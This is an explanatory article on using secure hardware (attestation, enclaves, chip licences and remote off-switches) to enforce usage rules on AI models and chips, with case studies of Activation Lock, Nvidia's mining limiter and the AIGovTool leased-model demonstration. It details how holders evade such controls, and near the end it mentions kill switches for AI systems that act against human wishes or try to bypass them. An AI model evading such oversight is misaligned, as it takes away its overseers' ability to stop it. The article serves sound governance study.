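# Using Secure Hardware in AI Chips to Enforce Usage Rules: Attestation, Secure Enclaves and Remote Disabling

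## How trusted hardware identifies itself and guards keys

Many processors contain a small trusted component that stores secret keys, checks which software the machine has started, and can prove the result to someone far away. Phone makers use these components to protect passcodes and payment cards, and cloud companies use them to keep compromised servers off their networks. Researchers and policy analysts have proposed using them in AI chips, the specialised processors that train and run large AI models. A company could then run its model in someone else's data centre without revealing the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and could set limits on the model's use. A company or a government might also be able to switch off the model, or the chip it runs on, remotely.

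According to *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already have many of the necessary features. But CNAS adds that manufacturers do not typically design the commercial versions to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. This matters because in most of the AI proposals, the party subject to the rules has the machine in its own building.

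The custodian is the party that owns a model's weights. The borrower runs the model on its own machines, and the custodian does not trust the borrower with the weights. The holder is whoever has physical possession of the machine, which is often the borrower but may be a cloud company.

### Hashes, key pairs and signatures

A hash is a short, fixed-length string computed from a file of any size. Nobody can feasibly find two files with the same hash, so it serves as the file's fingerprint. A key pair is two linked numbers, a private key that its owner keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. A signature is a string that only the holder of the private key can produce for a given message and that anyone with the public key can check.

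Anyone can also use a public key to encrypt a message that only the matching private key can decrypt. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular device or company. Chip makers use certificates to identify their chips to third parties.

### From the first instruction to the running program

All later security checks depend on the root of trust, a part of the chip with a secret key fixed at manufacture. The iPhone has a typical one. According to Apple's *The Secure Enclave*, each recent chip generates a random number in the factory and burns it into its own fuses. This happens entirely inside the chip's security subsystem, so neither Apple nor its suppliers get a copy. Software on the phone can have the hardware encrypt or decrypt data with keys derived from that number, but it cannot read the keys. If someone moves the phone's storage into another phone,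 the files on it are unreadable.

The root of trust also includes the first code that runs. In verified boot, each program checks the signature on the next one before starting it. Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices* describes read-only code, written into the chip during manufacture, that contains Apple's public key and uses it to check the bootloader. The bootloader then checks the core of the operating system. If the bootloader fails its check, the device enters a recovery mode and the user has to restore it over a cable. Google uses a similar process on its servers with Titan, a security chip it designed. Savagaonkar and Porter (2017) explain in *Titan in depth* that the chip sits between the server and the memory that stores its boot firmware, and holds the whole machine in reset until it has verified that firmware.

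Verified boot only shows whether the right company signed the software. A company with thousands of servers also wants to know which version each one started, so it needs measurements, which are hashes of the firmware or software a machine loaded. On Google's servers, every layer measures the next before handing over control. Titan then decrypts the server's credential, the key with which it identifies itself to other servers, only if the measurements match a policy Google set in advance. In Google Cloud's example, version A of the operating system's kernel has a flaw, so Google releases version B, issues each server a new credential tied to version B, and revokes the old ones. A server that still boots version A cannot decrypt its new credential, so it gets no jobs and no user data until it updates.

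This system ties permissions to software and already works in production data centres. It is an easy case, though, because Google makes the security chip, writes the policy and owns the building. The system has to defend against intruders and faulty software, but not against the owner.

PC games are a harder test because the player owns the machine and may want to cheat. Most recent PCs contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a standard security chip that records measurements and signs them. Under the rules in Activision's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat™ Update* (2026), PC players of Call of Duty need an active TPM and verified boot, and Microsoft's servers check both remotely. Players whose machines fail can use only one playlist in each of the two games the policy covers. Activision moved the check off the player's PC because cheats can make a local check falsely report a pass. Some honest players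 also fail because certain versions of AMD's TPM firmware return an error during the check, which a firmware update from the manufacturer fixes. A similar fault in a data centre could idle very expensive machines.

A TPM relies on another component to supply its measurements, and it does not isolate anything. Someone who controls the operating system of a PC with a working TPM can still read a model's weights from memory. Preventing this requires an enclave, a hardware-isolated area that shields code and data from the machine's owner and operating system. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes the basic method, in which the hardware encrypts data before they go into memory and decrypts them only when a computation needs them.

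The iPhone's Secure Enclave has its own processor and its own region of memory, which it encrypts with a new random key each time the phone starts. If anything outside the Secure Enclave alters that memory, it stops accepting requests until the phone restarts. It runs only software that Apple has signed. Cloud enclaves instead run whatever program the customer supplies, and some contain an entire virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others. The industry calls this confidential computing, and Nvidia has extended it to its data-centre GPUs.

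*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a primer on AMD's confidential virtual machines, describes what such an enclave has to withstand. AMD's design treats the hypervisor, the software that manages all the virtual machines on a server, as an attacker. It can read and write the host's memory, pause or copy a virtual machine, and control every device attached to it. The data it reads is still encrypted, because a separate small processor on the same chip creates each virtual machine's key and loads it directly into the memory controller, where the hypervisor has no access.

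### Remote attestation, step by step

An enclave is of little use to a distant custodian who cannot tell a real one from an imitation. Attestation closes that gap: it is a signed statement from the hardware that reports its measurements to a remote party. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, wrote the internet engineers' reference description, and one of their standard cases is a manufacturer that wants to hide a machine-learning model from the customers who own the devices it runs on. The manufacturer releases the model, or the key to an encrypted copy, only after the device has passed attestation. With a custodian and a borrower, the sequence runs like this:

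1. **Challenge.** The custodian sends a nonce, an unpredictable number that it uses once. Without it the borrower could record a good report today and replay it next month from a machine running something else.
2. **Measurement.** The hardware hashes the software as it loads it into the enclave. Strictly this happens at launch, before the challenge arrives, and the hardware keeps the result where the software cannot change it.
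3. **Signature.** The hardware signs the measurement together with the nonce, using a key that it derives from the secret in its fuses. The report usually also carries a new public key whose private half exists only inside the enclave.
4. **Certificate check.** The custodian follows the signature back to a certificate from the chip's maker. A borrower can easily write software that imitates an enclave and signs reports, but the maker will not have certified its key.
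5. **Comparison.** The custodian compares the measurement with an approved value, the hash of the program it agreed to. Skipping this step would leave it knowing only that a genuine chip was running something.
6. **Release.** If everything matches, the custodian encrypts the key to the weights with the enclave's public key and sends it. The borrower carries the message across its own network and cannot open it.

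The nonce shows only that the hardware signed the report after the challenge, so the machine's state may have changed since the measurement or may change a second later. Birkholz and colleagues accept this gap as unavoidable and let each user decide how old a report may be.

### One changed line

Suppose a custodian writes a small program for Amazon's enclaves. The program loads encrypted weights, answers questions, and has one line that stops it after 10,000 answers. When the custodian builds the program, Amazon's tool prints the program's measurement, a string of 96 hexadecimal digits. Say the string is the same one that AWS's *Cryptographic attestation*, documentation from Amazon's cloud business, gives for a "hello-world" sample program, which begins 7fb5c55b and ends 2efe23e4.

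The custodian now stores the key to the weights with Amazon's key service and sets a condition for its use. AWS's *Condition keys for Nitro Enclaves* explains that a key's owner can write a policy that permits decryption only when the hash in the enclave's signed report equals a specified value. When the borrower starts the program as delivered, the values match, the service unlocks the weights, and the model answers questions until it reaches 10,000.

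Next the borrower edits the line to read 10,000,000 and rebuilds. According to Anjuna, a vendor of enclave software, changing even a single bit of code changes the measurement completely. The altered program still starts, and the hardware, which is genuine, signs a true report. The key service compares the new measurement with the old one and denies the request because they differ. The weights stay encrypted, so the altered program has no model to run.

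Starting the original program in debug mode, which lets developers look inside it, does not help either. The hardware then reports a measurement of all zeros, which no sensible policy accepts.

The borrower can evade the limit on answers by shutting down the unaltered program after 9,999 answers and restarting it. The count in memory returns to zero, and because the measurement is still correct, the service releases the key again. The custodian can close this loophole by capping how often the service releases the key. Without a cap on releases, the program needs a hardware counter that only goes up and keeps its value through a restart. Google's Titan chip has one, which the company uses to make deletions from its audit logs detectable.

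Exact matching is also inconvenient whenever the custodian fixes a bug, because every new version of the program has a new hash. AWS therefore allows a policy to name the certificate that signed the program instead, but the custodian must then trust the signer, because any program the signer ever signs can use the key. Under either policy, Amazon supplies the hardware and holds the machine, so the scheme protects the custodian against a borrower who rents from Amazon but not against Amazon itself.

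### What a valid report proves

A valid report proves which software the machine loaded, and on which hardware. As Asad and colleagues put it, a measurement "is identity, not behavior". If the approved program contains a backdoor, the hardware will still report its hash accurately. If the program contains an ordinary bug, an attacker can exploit it by sending malicious input through its normal interface after the hardware has taken its measurement. The report also doesn't cover what the model writes, so a borrower could use all 10,000 answers to draft fraudulent letters and stay within the custodian's limit.

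The proof also depends on trusting the chip's maker. According to Asad and colleagues, AMD's customers replace trust in many parties with concentrated trust in one. That trust has failed at least once, when researchers chained firmware flaws to extract the secret from which AMD's first generation of these chips derived its signing keys, which let them forge reports. The design does not try to stop physical attacks on the machine, which a later section covers.

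These methods can therefore enforce a usage rule only if someone can write it into the measured software. Examples include a cap on answers, a requirement to log every request, and a ban on loading any weights except those with a given hash. A rule against using the model for fraud can't be written in directly. The custodian could add a filter that looks for fraud, and attestation would then prove that the enclave had loaded the filter, but not how much fraud it catches. Nor can these methods enforce rules about what the borrower does with the text once it has left the enclave.

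Even a simple expiry date is hard to enforce. Birkholz and colleagues note that many enclaves have no clock of their own and must get the time from outside, where the borrower can set it back.

### Switching off a model, switching off a chip

A model off-switch stops one model from answering but leaves the chip usable, so the borrower can still load another model on the same machine. It requires little beyond attestation, because the custodian simply stops releasing the key that decrypts the model's weights. It works only if the borrower has never had those weights in readable form.

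A chip off-switch stops or slows a chip, whatever it is running. It would work on chips running stolen weights or freely downloadable models, but it would disrupt harmless work just as much. The chip's maker or a regulator would control it, not the owner of any particular model. The usual proposal is a chip licence, a signed permission that expires. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which a licence covers a set amount of computation, counted by a meter on the chip. When that amount is used up, the chip shuts down or runs at reduced capacity until the operator obtains another licence.

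Either switch can work by command, where someone sends the machine an instruction to stop, or by expiry, where the machine stops unless someone renews its permission. The difference matters because the holder controls the machine's network connection. Under AMD's threat model, the hypervisor controls everything that enters and leaves an enclave, so a hostile holder can discard a stop command. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) makes the same argument about chips, saying there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to hardware that is in an unknown location, shielded and without an internet connection.

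Petrie proposes a deadman's switch, which stops the chip unless it keeps receiving permission to run. The chip stores an allowance that starts at zero whenever the power comes on. A valid licence raises the allowance, each operation lowers it by one, and the chip halts when it reaches zero. The principle is older than the AI proposals. Birkholz and colleagues describe a watchdog timer that forces a computer to reboot unless it keeps receiving fresh proof that the computer is healthy. The timer defends against malware that takes control of the machine and blocks updates.

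The table shows what happens when someone cuts the network connection.

| | Stop by command | Stop by expiry |
|---|---|---|
| **Model off-switch** | The command never arrives. The enclave already has the key, so the model goes on answering until a restart, when it needs the key again. | The model stops when its current permission runs out. The chip can still do other work. |
| **Chip off-switch** | The command never arrives, and the chip goes on running anything. | The chip halts or slows down for all work once its allowance is spent. |

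The restart in the first cell limits use only if the approved program never saves the key on the machine. The limits in the expiry column require a measure of use that the holder cannot turn back. Because clocks may not be trustworthy, designers tend to count work done instead of days.

Expiry also affects an honest operator with a broken cable in the same way as someone evading the rules. Petrie proposes issuing licences that last for days and, in an emergency, sending new ones by satellite link or on a storage device carried to the site. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a proposal for an international system to pause AI development, likewise allows chips to request extensions through human intermediaries. A machine can therefore be subject to a licence even if it stays off the internet permanently.

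Longer licences make outages less disruptive but delay shutdown. If a regulator issues a seven-day licence on Monday and changes its mind on Tuesday, the chip can run for six more days. O'Gara and colleagues leave open how large a licence should be. Expiry also carries a risk that a shutdown command does not. Petrie warns that if an attacker destroyed every copy of the keys that sign the licences, all the chips that depend on them would stop permanently.

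## Rules already enforced in phones and graphics cards

Apple and Nvidia have both built usage rules into consumer products. Apple's Activation Lock, which is still in use, stops anyone but the owner from setting up a stolen iPhone and has probably made stolen phones harder to resell. In 2021, Nvidia introduced a limiter that slowed down consumer graphics cards when their owners used them to mine cryptocurrency. Within weeks, owners could sometimes get around it, and it became obsolete in September 2022, when Ethereum, the cryptocurrency it targeted, stopped using mining.

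### Setting up a locked iPhone

A thief who doesn't know an iPhone's passcode can try to erase the phone and set it up as new. According to Apple's *Activation Lock security*, once the user has chosen a Wi-Fi network, the phone requests an activation certificate, a signed permission to finish the set-up, from an Apple server. If the owner had turned on Activation Lock, the phone prompts for the password to the owner's account. Set-up can't continue without a valid certificate.

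Apple's server decides whether to issue the certificate, and the phone only has to stop if it doesn't get one, so the phone doesn't need a list of stolen phones. Apple can also change whether a particular phone gets a certificate without modifying the phone, for instance when the owner sells it and removes the lock.

This arrangement also works well against a thief who cuts the phone off from the network. The Metropolitan Police's *Met seizes hundreds of stolen phones as thefts hit four-year low* (2026) describes London officers wading into a pond to retrieve six phones wrapped in foil. Thieves use foil to block signals and hinder tracking, and it would also block a command to lock the phone. But foil doesn't help a thief set up the phone, which has to go online to get its certificate. The permission does not expire, however, so a phone that is already set up can stay offline and keep working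 for anyone who can unlock it.

Apple's description of Activation Lock on the iPhone mentions the set-up program and the server, but not the Secure Enclave. The Secure Enclave can sign an attestation that includes the device's identifiers. Apple can match this attestation to a specific activation record, and then to a manufacturing record, but it presents this as a general way to identify devices, not as a step in Activation Lock. Verified boot probably matters more to the lock, because it prevents a thief from installing an altered operating system that skips the activation request.

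On Macs with Apple's own chips, the check comes earlier. The bootloader looks for a valid policy file and checks that numbers in it match values in a protected storage component. If the file is missing or the numbers don't match, the Mac starts a recovery system, which requests the activation certificate and, on a locked Mac, prompts for the owner's password. The Mac needs that certificate to make a new policy file, and the bootloader will not start macOS without the file.

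### What happened to theft and resale

Apple introduced the lock in September 2013, at first as an option owners had to switch on. Officials soon credited it with a fall in thefts. The news report *Cell phone thefts down sharply in SF, NY, London* gives police figures from January 2013 to December 2014, when iPhone robberies fell by 25% in New York and 40% in San Francisco. Robberies of all phones fell by 16% in New York and 27% in San Francisco.

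Robberies and thefts of every kind in San Francisco also fell, by 22% from 2013 to 2014, according to CIO's *Drop in smartphone thefts after kill-switch introduction*. iPhone thefts fell by 40% over the same period. If they would otherwise have followed the overall trend, the lock and anything else particular to iPhones account for only 18 percentage points of that drop.

Some thieves also seem to have switched to other phones. WBUR's *iPhone Kill Switch Reducing Theft* (2014) reports that thefts of Samsung products rose as iPhone thefts fell, and that New York's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, took this to mean that criminals were choosing phones without a kill switch. If Schneiderman was right, the lock deterred thieves from stealing iPhones, but some of them stole from Samsung owners instead.

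*Reducing Mobile Phone Theft and Improving Security* (Behavioural Insights Team, 2016) has the best national figures, which cover England and Wales. The share of phone owners who had a phone stolen fell from 1.7% to 1.2% between the 2013/14 and 2014/15 crime surveys, the largest fall in recent years. The team thought that manufacturers' security features had probably played a significant part but could not be certain. In London, iPhone thefts fell from over 1,000 a week in 2014 to 800 a week in 2015. Even so, Apple's share of all stolen phones rose slightly, from 56% in the team's earlier analysis to 58.8%. This rise is hard to interpret because the team had no market-share data for 2015 and Samsung had introduced its own lock by then.

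A decade later, criminals were exporting stolen phones on a large scale. London police recorded 81,439 phone thefts and robberies in 2024. The Metropolitan Police's *Met and Apple join forces to disrupt global criminal networks* describes one smuggling network that sent up to 40,000 stolen phones from Britain to China in 2024 and 2025, about 40% of those stolen in London at that time.

The Metropolitan Police gave Apple the details of 4,177 stolen iPhones. *Met Police urges phone manufacturers to fix security issues fuelling thefts* reports that 70% had the lock on and 84% later connected to Apple's network, mostly from abroad. At least 54% were therefore locked and later connected. The police took the connections as evidence that people overseas were using the phones. Many of the phones may have been in use, but a locked phone also contacts Apple when someone tries and fails to set it up,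 so the figures do not show how often buyers could use a phone despite the lock.

A locked phone still has value as parts. Apple (2025) acknowledges that a stolen phone that nobody can reactivate "will most likely be stripped for parts". Apple (2024) had already announced that it would extend the lock to parts. When a phone under repair detects a part from a locked device, it restricts that part's calibration, which makes the part less useful but does not stop it from working. A man interviewed for 6abc's *Stolen iPhones being tracked to black market in China*, an American television investigation, said that stolen iPhones were now really only good for scrap parts.

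Some thieves did get past the lock itself. 9to5Mac's *Apple working with British police to tackle iPhone theft* relays a BBC report from June 2026 that illicit software had let thieves reset stolen iPhones and sell them abroad as new. Mark Rowley, the head of London's police, said Apple believed it had solved the problem, and that thieves had not reset "the vast majority" of phones stolen in recent weeks. London recorded 39,793 phone thefts and robberies from January to August 2026, down from 49,136 in the same months of 2025. But the police ran an intensive crackdown over the same period, with more than 700 arrests in September alone, and nobody has separated its effect from Apple's.

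As phones have become more secure, thieves have turned to tricking or threatening owners into giving up their passwords. The Metropolitan Police report that criminals increasingly contact victims on another device, posing as trusted organisations, to get the password. If a thief enters the right password, the server issues the certificate, as Apple designed it to. A body that issued licences for AI chips would have to expect similar fraud.

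### Nvidia's limit on mining

Graphics cards do many simple calculations at once, which suits both games and cryptocurrency mining. To mine a currency such as Ethereum, a card hashes one input after another in search of an output that the currency's rules reward. A miner's expected income is proportional to the hash rate, which is the number of attempts per second.

In early 2021, gamers were competing with cryptocurrency miners for graphics cards. Nvidia's *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* announced that the driver for the RTX 3060, a new card that went on sale on 25 February, would detect "specific attributes" of Ethereum's mining algorithm and cut the hash rate, or mining speed, by about 50%. A driver is the program an operating system uses to control the card. Nvidia offered miners a separate line of processors with no graphics output.

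An owner could get around a limit that existed only in the driver by installing a different driver. TweakTown's *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060* quotes Bryan Del Rizzo, Nvidia's public relations director, as saying that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware prevented anyone from removing the limiter. The driver recognised the mining, and the chip and firmware presumably checked that Nvidia had approved the driver.

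In mid-March Nvidia released a developer driver that removed the RTX 3060's limit on Ethereum mining in some configurations. The company admitted that it had included the internal code responsible by accident, according to Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again*. A handshake could not prevent this, because the driver was genuine. Amazon's enclave customers take the same risk when they accept any program from a trusted signer instead of one exact program.

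Nvidia restored the limiter in a later driver, but miners who had the earlier driver had good reason not to update. Google avoids this problem on its own servers by tying each credential to a software version. CNAS proposes a similar safeguard for AI chips, in which a security module would block the chip from operating unless its firmware was up to date.

Miners could also get around the limiter by mining a currency whose algorithm it did not target. TechRadar's *Cryptominers have already cracked Nvidia's RTX 3060 hash rate limiter* relays a report that some cards were mining at full speed, apparently in this way. The limiter lost its original purpose in September 2022, when Ethereum replaced mining with a different method of confirming transactions.

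### Why a computation is harder to recognise than a device

To enforce Activation Lock, Apple needs to know only which device is requesting activation and whether the owner's account has released it. Neither depends on how a thief uses the phone, and the account record is on Apple's server, where the thief cannot edit it. Nvidia's driver, by contrast, had to detect Ethereum mining by examining the work itself, on a computer that the miner controlled.

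Activation Lock and the limiter also differ in who tries to defeat them. Phone owners want Activation Lock, and the person trying to defeat it is usually a thief, whereas the limiter worked against the buyer of the card. Most proposals for AI chips resemble the limiter in this respect, since the operator bound by the rule would often own the chip and might gain from evading it.

Mining should be one of the easier computations to recognise, because everyone who mines a given currency has to compute the same hash function or the network rejects the result. Yet a miner could escape the limiter by changing currency. Running at half speed halves a card's earnings from Ethereum, so switching is worthwhile if another currency pays more than half of Ethereum's full rate. Nvidia could add that currency to the limiter, but the next one would require another update, which the owner would have to install.

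AI training is probably harder to recognise than cryptocurrency mining. In training, the chip repeatedly runs examples through a model, measures the error and adjusts the model's weights to reduce it. Most of the arithmetic is multiplication of large grids of numbers. The same operation makes up most of the arithmetic in running a finished model and much of it in some scientific computing. Training does have distinctive features, such as the repeated changes to the weights, but its details are not fixed. Miners earn nothing unless they use the hash function their network requires, while a developer can change the size of the grids, the precision of the numbers or the order of some steps and still get a useful model.

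The scale of a training run is also hard to determine from a single chip. Suppose a rule applies only to runs on more than 10,000 chips. A chip in such a run may perform nearly the same operations as one in a hospital's small cluster training a model to read X-rays. To tell them apart, the hardware would need reliable information about the other chips, but the operator controls the cables between them.

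Mistakes would slow down legitimate work. Nvidia's announcement of the limiter listed weather simulation, gene sequencing, deep learning and robotics among the uses people had found for its processors. If a data centre ran 10,000 jobs and 100 of them broke the rule, a detector that caught 95% of the forbidden jobs and wrongly flagged 2% of the others would slow down 95 forbidden jobs and 198 permitted ones. About two-thirds of the slowed jobs would therefore be permitted.

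A detector might still be useful if evading it made training much less efficient. Large training runs depend on using the chips efficiently, so having to slow a run by a third to disguise it would be a serious drawback for a developer. The mining case is little help in estimating the actual slowdown, because miners can switch to another currency without disguising anything.

Designers can avoid much of this difficulty by having the hardware check a program's identity instead of its workload. The hardware then runs only approved programs, much as the iPhone refuses to install unauthorised apps. For AI chips, CNAS favours verification, in which the user makes a claim about the work, such as how much computation a training run used, and the hardware provides evidence that another party can check. Somebody still has to examine the program and decide what it does, but can do so in advance and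 with access to the source code. Requiring approval for each program would burden AI researchers and others who write new ones every day. Chip licences are simpler still, because they can depend only on whether a particular chip has current permission to run.

Online games have a milder rule of this kind. CNAS notes that many multiplayer games now use a TPM to prevent cheating, as in Activision's check on Call of Duty players. The check does not have to recognise cheating while it happens, and a player who fails it still has a fully working computer. Activision can enforce the rule because players need its servers, just as anyone setting up an iPhone needs Apple's. Miners who had an RTX 3060, by contrast, needed nothing further from Nvidia.

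## The 2023 demonstration of a leased model in an Intel enclave

In November 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce extreme risks from AI, and Mithril Security, a Paris start-up, released AIGovTool, a working demonstration of a leased AI model. The model runs inside an enclave on the borrower's machine and needs permission from the custodian's server to keep answering queries. A locked iPhone similarly depends on Apple's server, but only during set-up.

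According to the Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023), a borrower who receives a model the ordinary way can easily copy the weights without the custodian finding out. The two organisations wanted to guarantee that the borrower could not read the weights, that the custodian would get a trustworthy record of how much computing the model did, and that the custodian could stop the model with an off-switch the borrower could not remove. The institute suggests that the United States could lease advanced models to its allies in this way while the allies' data also stayed confidential. The demonstration used a small model that reads chest X-rays.

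### The machine and the model

Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute* describes three components. The custodian's server sends out the model, tracks its use and grants or refuses permission. The enclave server runs on the borrower's machine and holds the model it receives. End users, such as the borrower's staff, send queries to the enclave through a client program.

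The enclave server ran on a third-generation Intel Xeon, a server processor with Software Guard Extensions (SGX), Intel's technology for shielding a single program. In Mithril's scenario, the custodian ships this server to the borrower. But Mithril's instructions for trying the tool use virtual machines on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft holds those machines, so the borrower in such a test could not open them.

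The model was COVIDNet, which estimates from a chest X-ray whether a patient has COVID-19. Mithril probably used the second version, since that is the example in the documentation for its earlier enclave software. Pavlova, Terhljan and colleagues (2021) report in *COVID-Net CXR-2* that this version has 8.8 million parameters and classified 96.3% of 400 test images correctly. A language model with 70 billion parameters is about 8,000 times as large.

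COVIDNet was also already public. Wang, Lin and Wong (2020) released the first version openly in *COVID-Net*, calling it "by no means a production-ready solution", and the second version was open too. The enclave was therefore protecting weights that anyone could download, which is reasonable for a demonstration but gave nobody a reason to attack the enclave.

### A lease of 100 queries

Suppose a clinic borrows the model and the custodian allows it 100 queries, each of them one X-ray. Mithril's workflow has nine steps:

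1. The custodian ships the enclave server to the clinic. The server contains the program with its restrictions, but no model.
2. The custodian starts its own server and sets the clinic's budget at 100 queries.
3. The clinic starts the enclave server, which contacts the custodian's server and sends an attestation report. The two machines set up an encrypted connection tied to that report.
4. The custodian's server checks the report and sends the model over the connection.
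5. A radiologist at the clinic sends the first X-ray to the enclave.
6. The enclave confirms that the clinic is within its budget, runs the model and returns a probability of COVID-19. The clinic has 99 queries left.
7. The 101st X-ray exceeds the budget, so the enclave requests more queries from the custodian's server.
8. The custodian approves the request, perhaps for another 50, or refuses it.
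9. At any time, the custodian can shut down its server, after which further queries fail.

The connection in the third step uses attested TLS, which ties the encryption key to the attestation report so that only the enclave that produced the report can decrypt the weights. Ordinary TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, would keep outsiders from reading the weights on their way to the clinic, but the custodian would not know what kind of program was receiving them. If the report were not tied to the key, the clinic could run a genuine enclave and present its report over a connection that ended in an ordinary program.

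Mithril describes the budget check in two ways. In its account of the demonstration, the enclave consults the custodian's server before every query. In the nine steps, the enclave checks the budget itself and contacts the server only when the budget runs out. If the custodian shuts down its server after the clinic has used 40 of its 100 queries, the 41st query fails under the first description, but under the second the clinic can still use the remaining 60. Mithril also says the off-switch blocks all future use immediately, which is true only under the first description.

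A borrower could also try to reset the count by restarting the program, as in the earlier example of an enclave on Amazon's cloud. Here a restart wipes the model from the enclave, so the clinic has to return to the third step and request the weights from the custodian's server again. If the server has a record of 60 earlier queries, it can grant the remaining 40. But if it grants a new 100 at every start, the clinic can keep restarting and never run out. The clinic could also get extra queries by running several enclaves at once, unless the server added up their use. If the enclave reported to the server only when the limit was reached, the server would have no record of how many queries the clinic had used before a restart. To be safe, it would have to count all 100 as used.

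### How well the enclave guards the weights

Mithril built AIGovTool on BlindAI, its earlier open-source software for running models inside SGX enclaves. Like Amazon's enclaves, SGX enclaves let a remote party approve either one exact program, identified by its measurement, or any program from a trusted signer. Mithril Security's *BlindAI Core Security Assessment* (2023) explains that BlindAI relies only on the measurement. Mithril still signs the enclave with a dummy key, mainly to keep the launch software from starting it in debug mode.

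If AIGovTool follows the same policy, a borrower who deletes the budget check will not receive the weights, and the off-switch is hard to remove for the same reason.

The approved program could still have bugs that leak the weights, and ordinary bugs can become more dangerous inside an enclave. Developers of web-server software usually assume they can trust the operating system, but under SGX the borrower may control it. Because the operating system decides when each part of the enclave's program runs, the borrower can then create the precise timing that some bugs require, which an attacker on the internet could rarely do. Mithril therefore chose two small web libraries that it could review itself, accepting that they had seen less real-world use than the popular alternative and probably contained bugs that the alternative did not.

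Mithril also hired the French security company Quarkslab to audit BlindAI over 40 days between January and March 2023. Goudarzi, Aumaitre and Tofighi Shirazi (2023) reported one low-severity vulnerability and seven weaknesses that they classed as informative only. The vulnerability let someone exhaust the server's memory by uploading several models. Mithril restricted uploads to administrators, but pointed out that SGX does not guarantee that a program will keep running. SGX protects a program's secrets and prevents tampering, but whoever controls the machine can always stop the program.

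The auditors found nothing exploitable, but they tested an early version of BlindAI months before Mithril began work on AIGovTool in July. They did not examine the code for the budget or the off-switch. They tested only the server side and warned that attackers could get in through BlindAI's client, which was out of scope. That client checks the enclave's attestation, a job the custodian's server does in AIGovTool before it releases the weights, so the audit offers little assurance about the code that decides who receives them.

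Even with a perfect enclave, the borrower receives the model's answers, and with enough of them it could train its own model to imitate the leased one. A query budget limits how many answers the borrower can collect.

### What a budget of queries measures

The custodian was supposed to learn how much computing the model was doing, but AIGovTool counts queries. For COVIDNet, the two measures are nearly equivalent because the software resizes every X-ray to 480 by 480 pixels. Pavlova and colleagues report that processing one X-ray takes 5.6 billion multiply-adds (a multiplication followed by an addition). A limit of 100 queries therefore allows 560 billion multiply-adds, whichever X-rays the clinic sends.

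The amount of computing that a 100-query budget allows depends on the model. ResNet-50, a widely used image model, needs 17.75 billion multiply-adds per image, about three times as many as COVIDNet.

With a language model, two queries to the same model can differ enormously. Such a model processes text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words, and does more work the more tokens it reads and writes. Prices give a rough idea of the difference. Tech Jacks Solutions reports that Anthropic announced a price of $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for the preview of a model that it had decided not to release openly. At those rates, the cost of two queries would be:

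| | Input tokens | Output tokens | Price of one query | Price of 100 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A one-line question** | 40 | 8 | $0.002 | $0.20 |
| **A long report to analyse** | 100,000 | 10,000 | $3.75 | $375 |

The long query costs 1,875 times as much as the short one, but each would use one unit of the budget. A borrower with a budget of 100 queries would therefore have an incentive to pack dozens of questions into each. The program in the enclave handles every token, so it can easily count tokens instead of queries. A custodian worried about a particular kind of use, such as someone collecting answers to train a copy of the model, would probably want limits on both tokens and queries.

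Whatever the unit, the count covers only the leased model. It gives the custodian no information about other models on the borrower's machines.

### An off-switch that sends no signal

Tom's Hardware, reporting on a paper about regulating AI through its chips, describes kill switches that could remotely deactivate hardware used maliciously. Forzani (2026), in a Princeton thesis, designed a switch of this kind for GPUs. A trusted monitor outside the system sends a 64-byte message, the chip checks it with a stored secret key, and a hardware module then disables or slows the chip. A counter prevents anyone from reusing an old message. The design is meant to work even if software on the machine, including the AI model, tries to bypass it.

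In AIGovTool, the custodian stops the model from answering by turning off its own server, so that the enclave no longer receives approvals, rather than by sending such a message. This disables the model and not the chip, which is what Forzani's design disables.

Tom's Hardware notes that remote deactivation works only if outsiders can reach the hardware. With AIGovTool, a borrower gains nothing by unplugging the network cable, because this has the same effect on the model as the custodian's shutdown.

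The drawback is that an accidental failure has the same effect. A server that works 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month, during which the clinic cannot use the model. Tom's Hardware warns that a criminal who gained control of a kill switch could cut off legitimate users. An attacker could also do this without controlling the custodian's server, by flooding it with traffic until it stopped responding. An ally that leased a model from the United States could lose access if an undersea cable were damaged or if Washington changed its policy.

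Approving queries in batches would involve the same trade-off as issuing longer chip licences. If the clinic reads 10 X-rays an hour, a fresh batch of 20 queries would last through a two-hour outage, but the clinic could also use those queries after the custodian had decided to end the lease. It could save them for weeks, because a batch limits the number of queries but sets no deadline for using them. A custodian who wants to be able to switch the model off quickly therefore needs small batches and a very reliable server.

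AIGovTool's switch is also meant for use against a borrower who breaks an agreement, whereas much of the recent interest in kill switches concerns AI systems that act against human wishes. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. The demonstration does not help answer that question, because its model classifies X-rays and cannot try to evade anyone.

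### Which usage rules an enclave can carry

The enclave can enforce a rule if the approved program can check, before it answers a request, whether the request complies. The program can use only the request, its own records and messages from the custodian's server. Millet's *Mithril Security Summer Update* lists the rules that AIGovTool enforces: limits on consumption, limits on the rate of use and the off-switch. The table applies the test to these limits on use and to three other rules a custodian might want.

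| Rule | What the program needs to know | How a borrower might get around it |
|---|---|---|
| **At most 100 queries** | How many queries the borrower has already used | By restarting, if the custodian's server keeps no record |
| **At most 10 queries an hour** | How much time has passed | By changing the clock, if the program relies on the borrower's machine for the time |
| **No use after 31 December** | Today's date | In the same way |
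| **Named users only** | Who is sending the request | By lending out a user's credentials or passing on the answers |
| **No harmful purposes** | What the user will do with the answer | By keeping the purpose to themselves |

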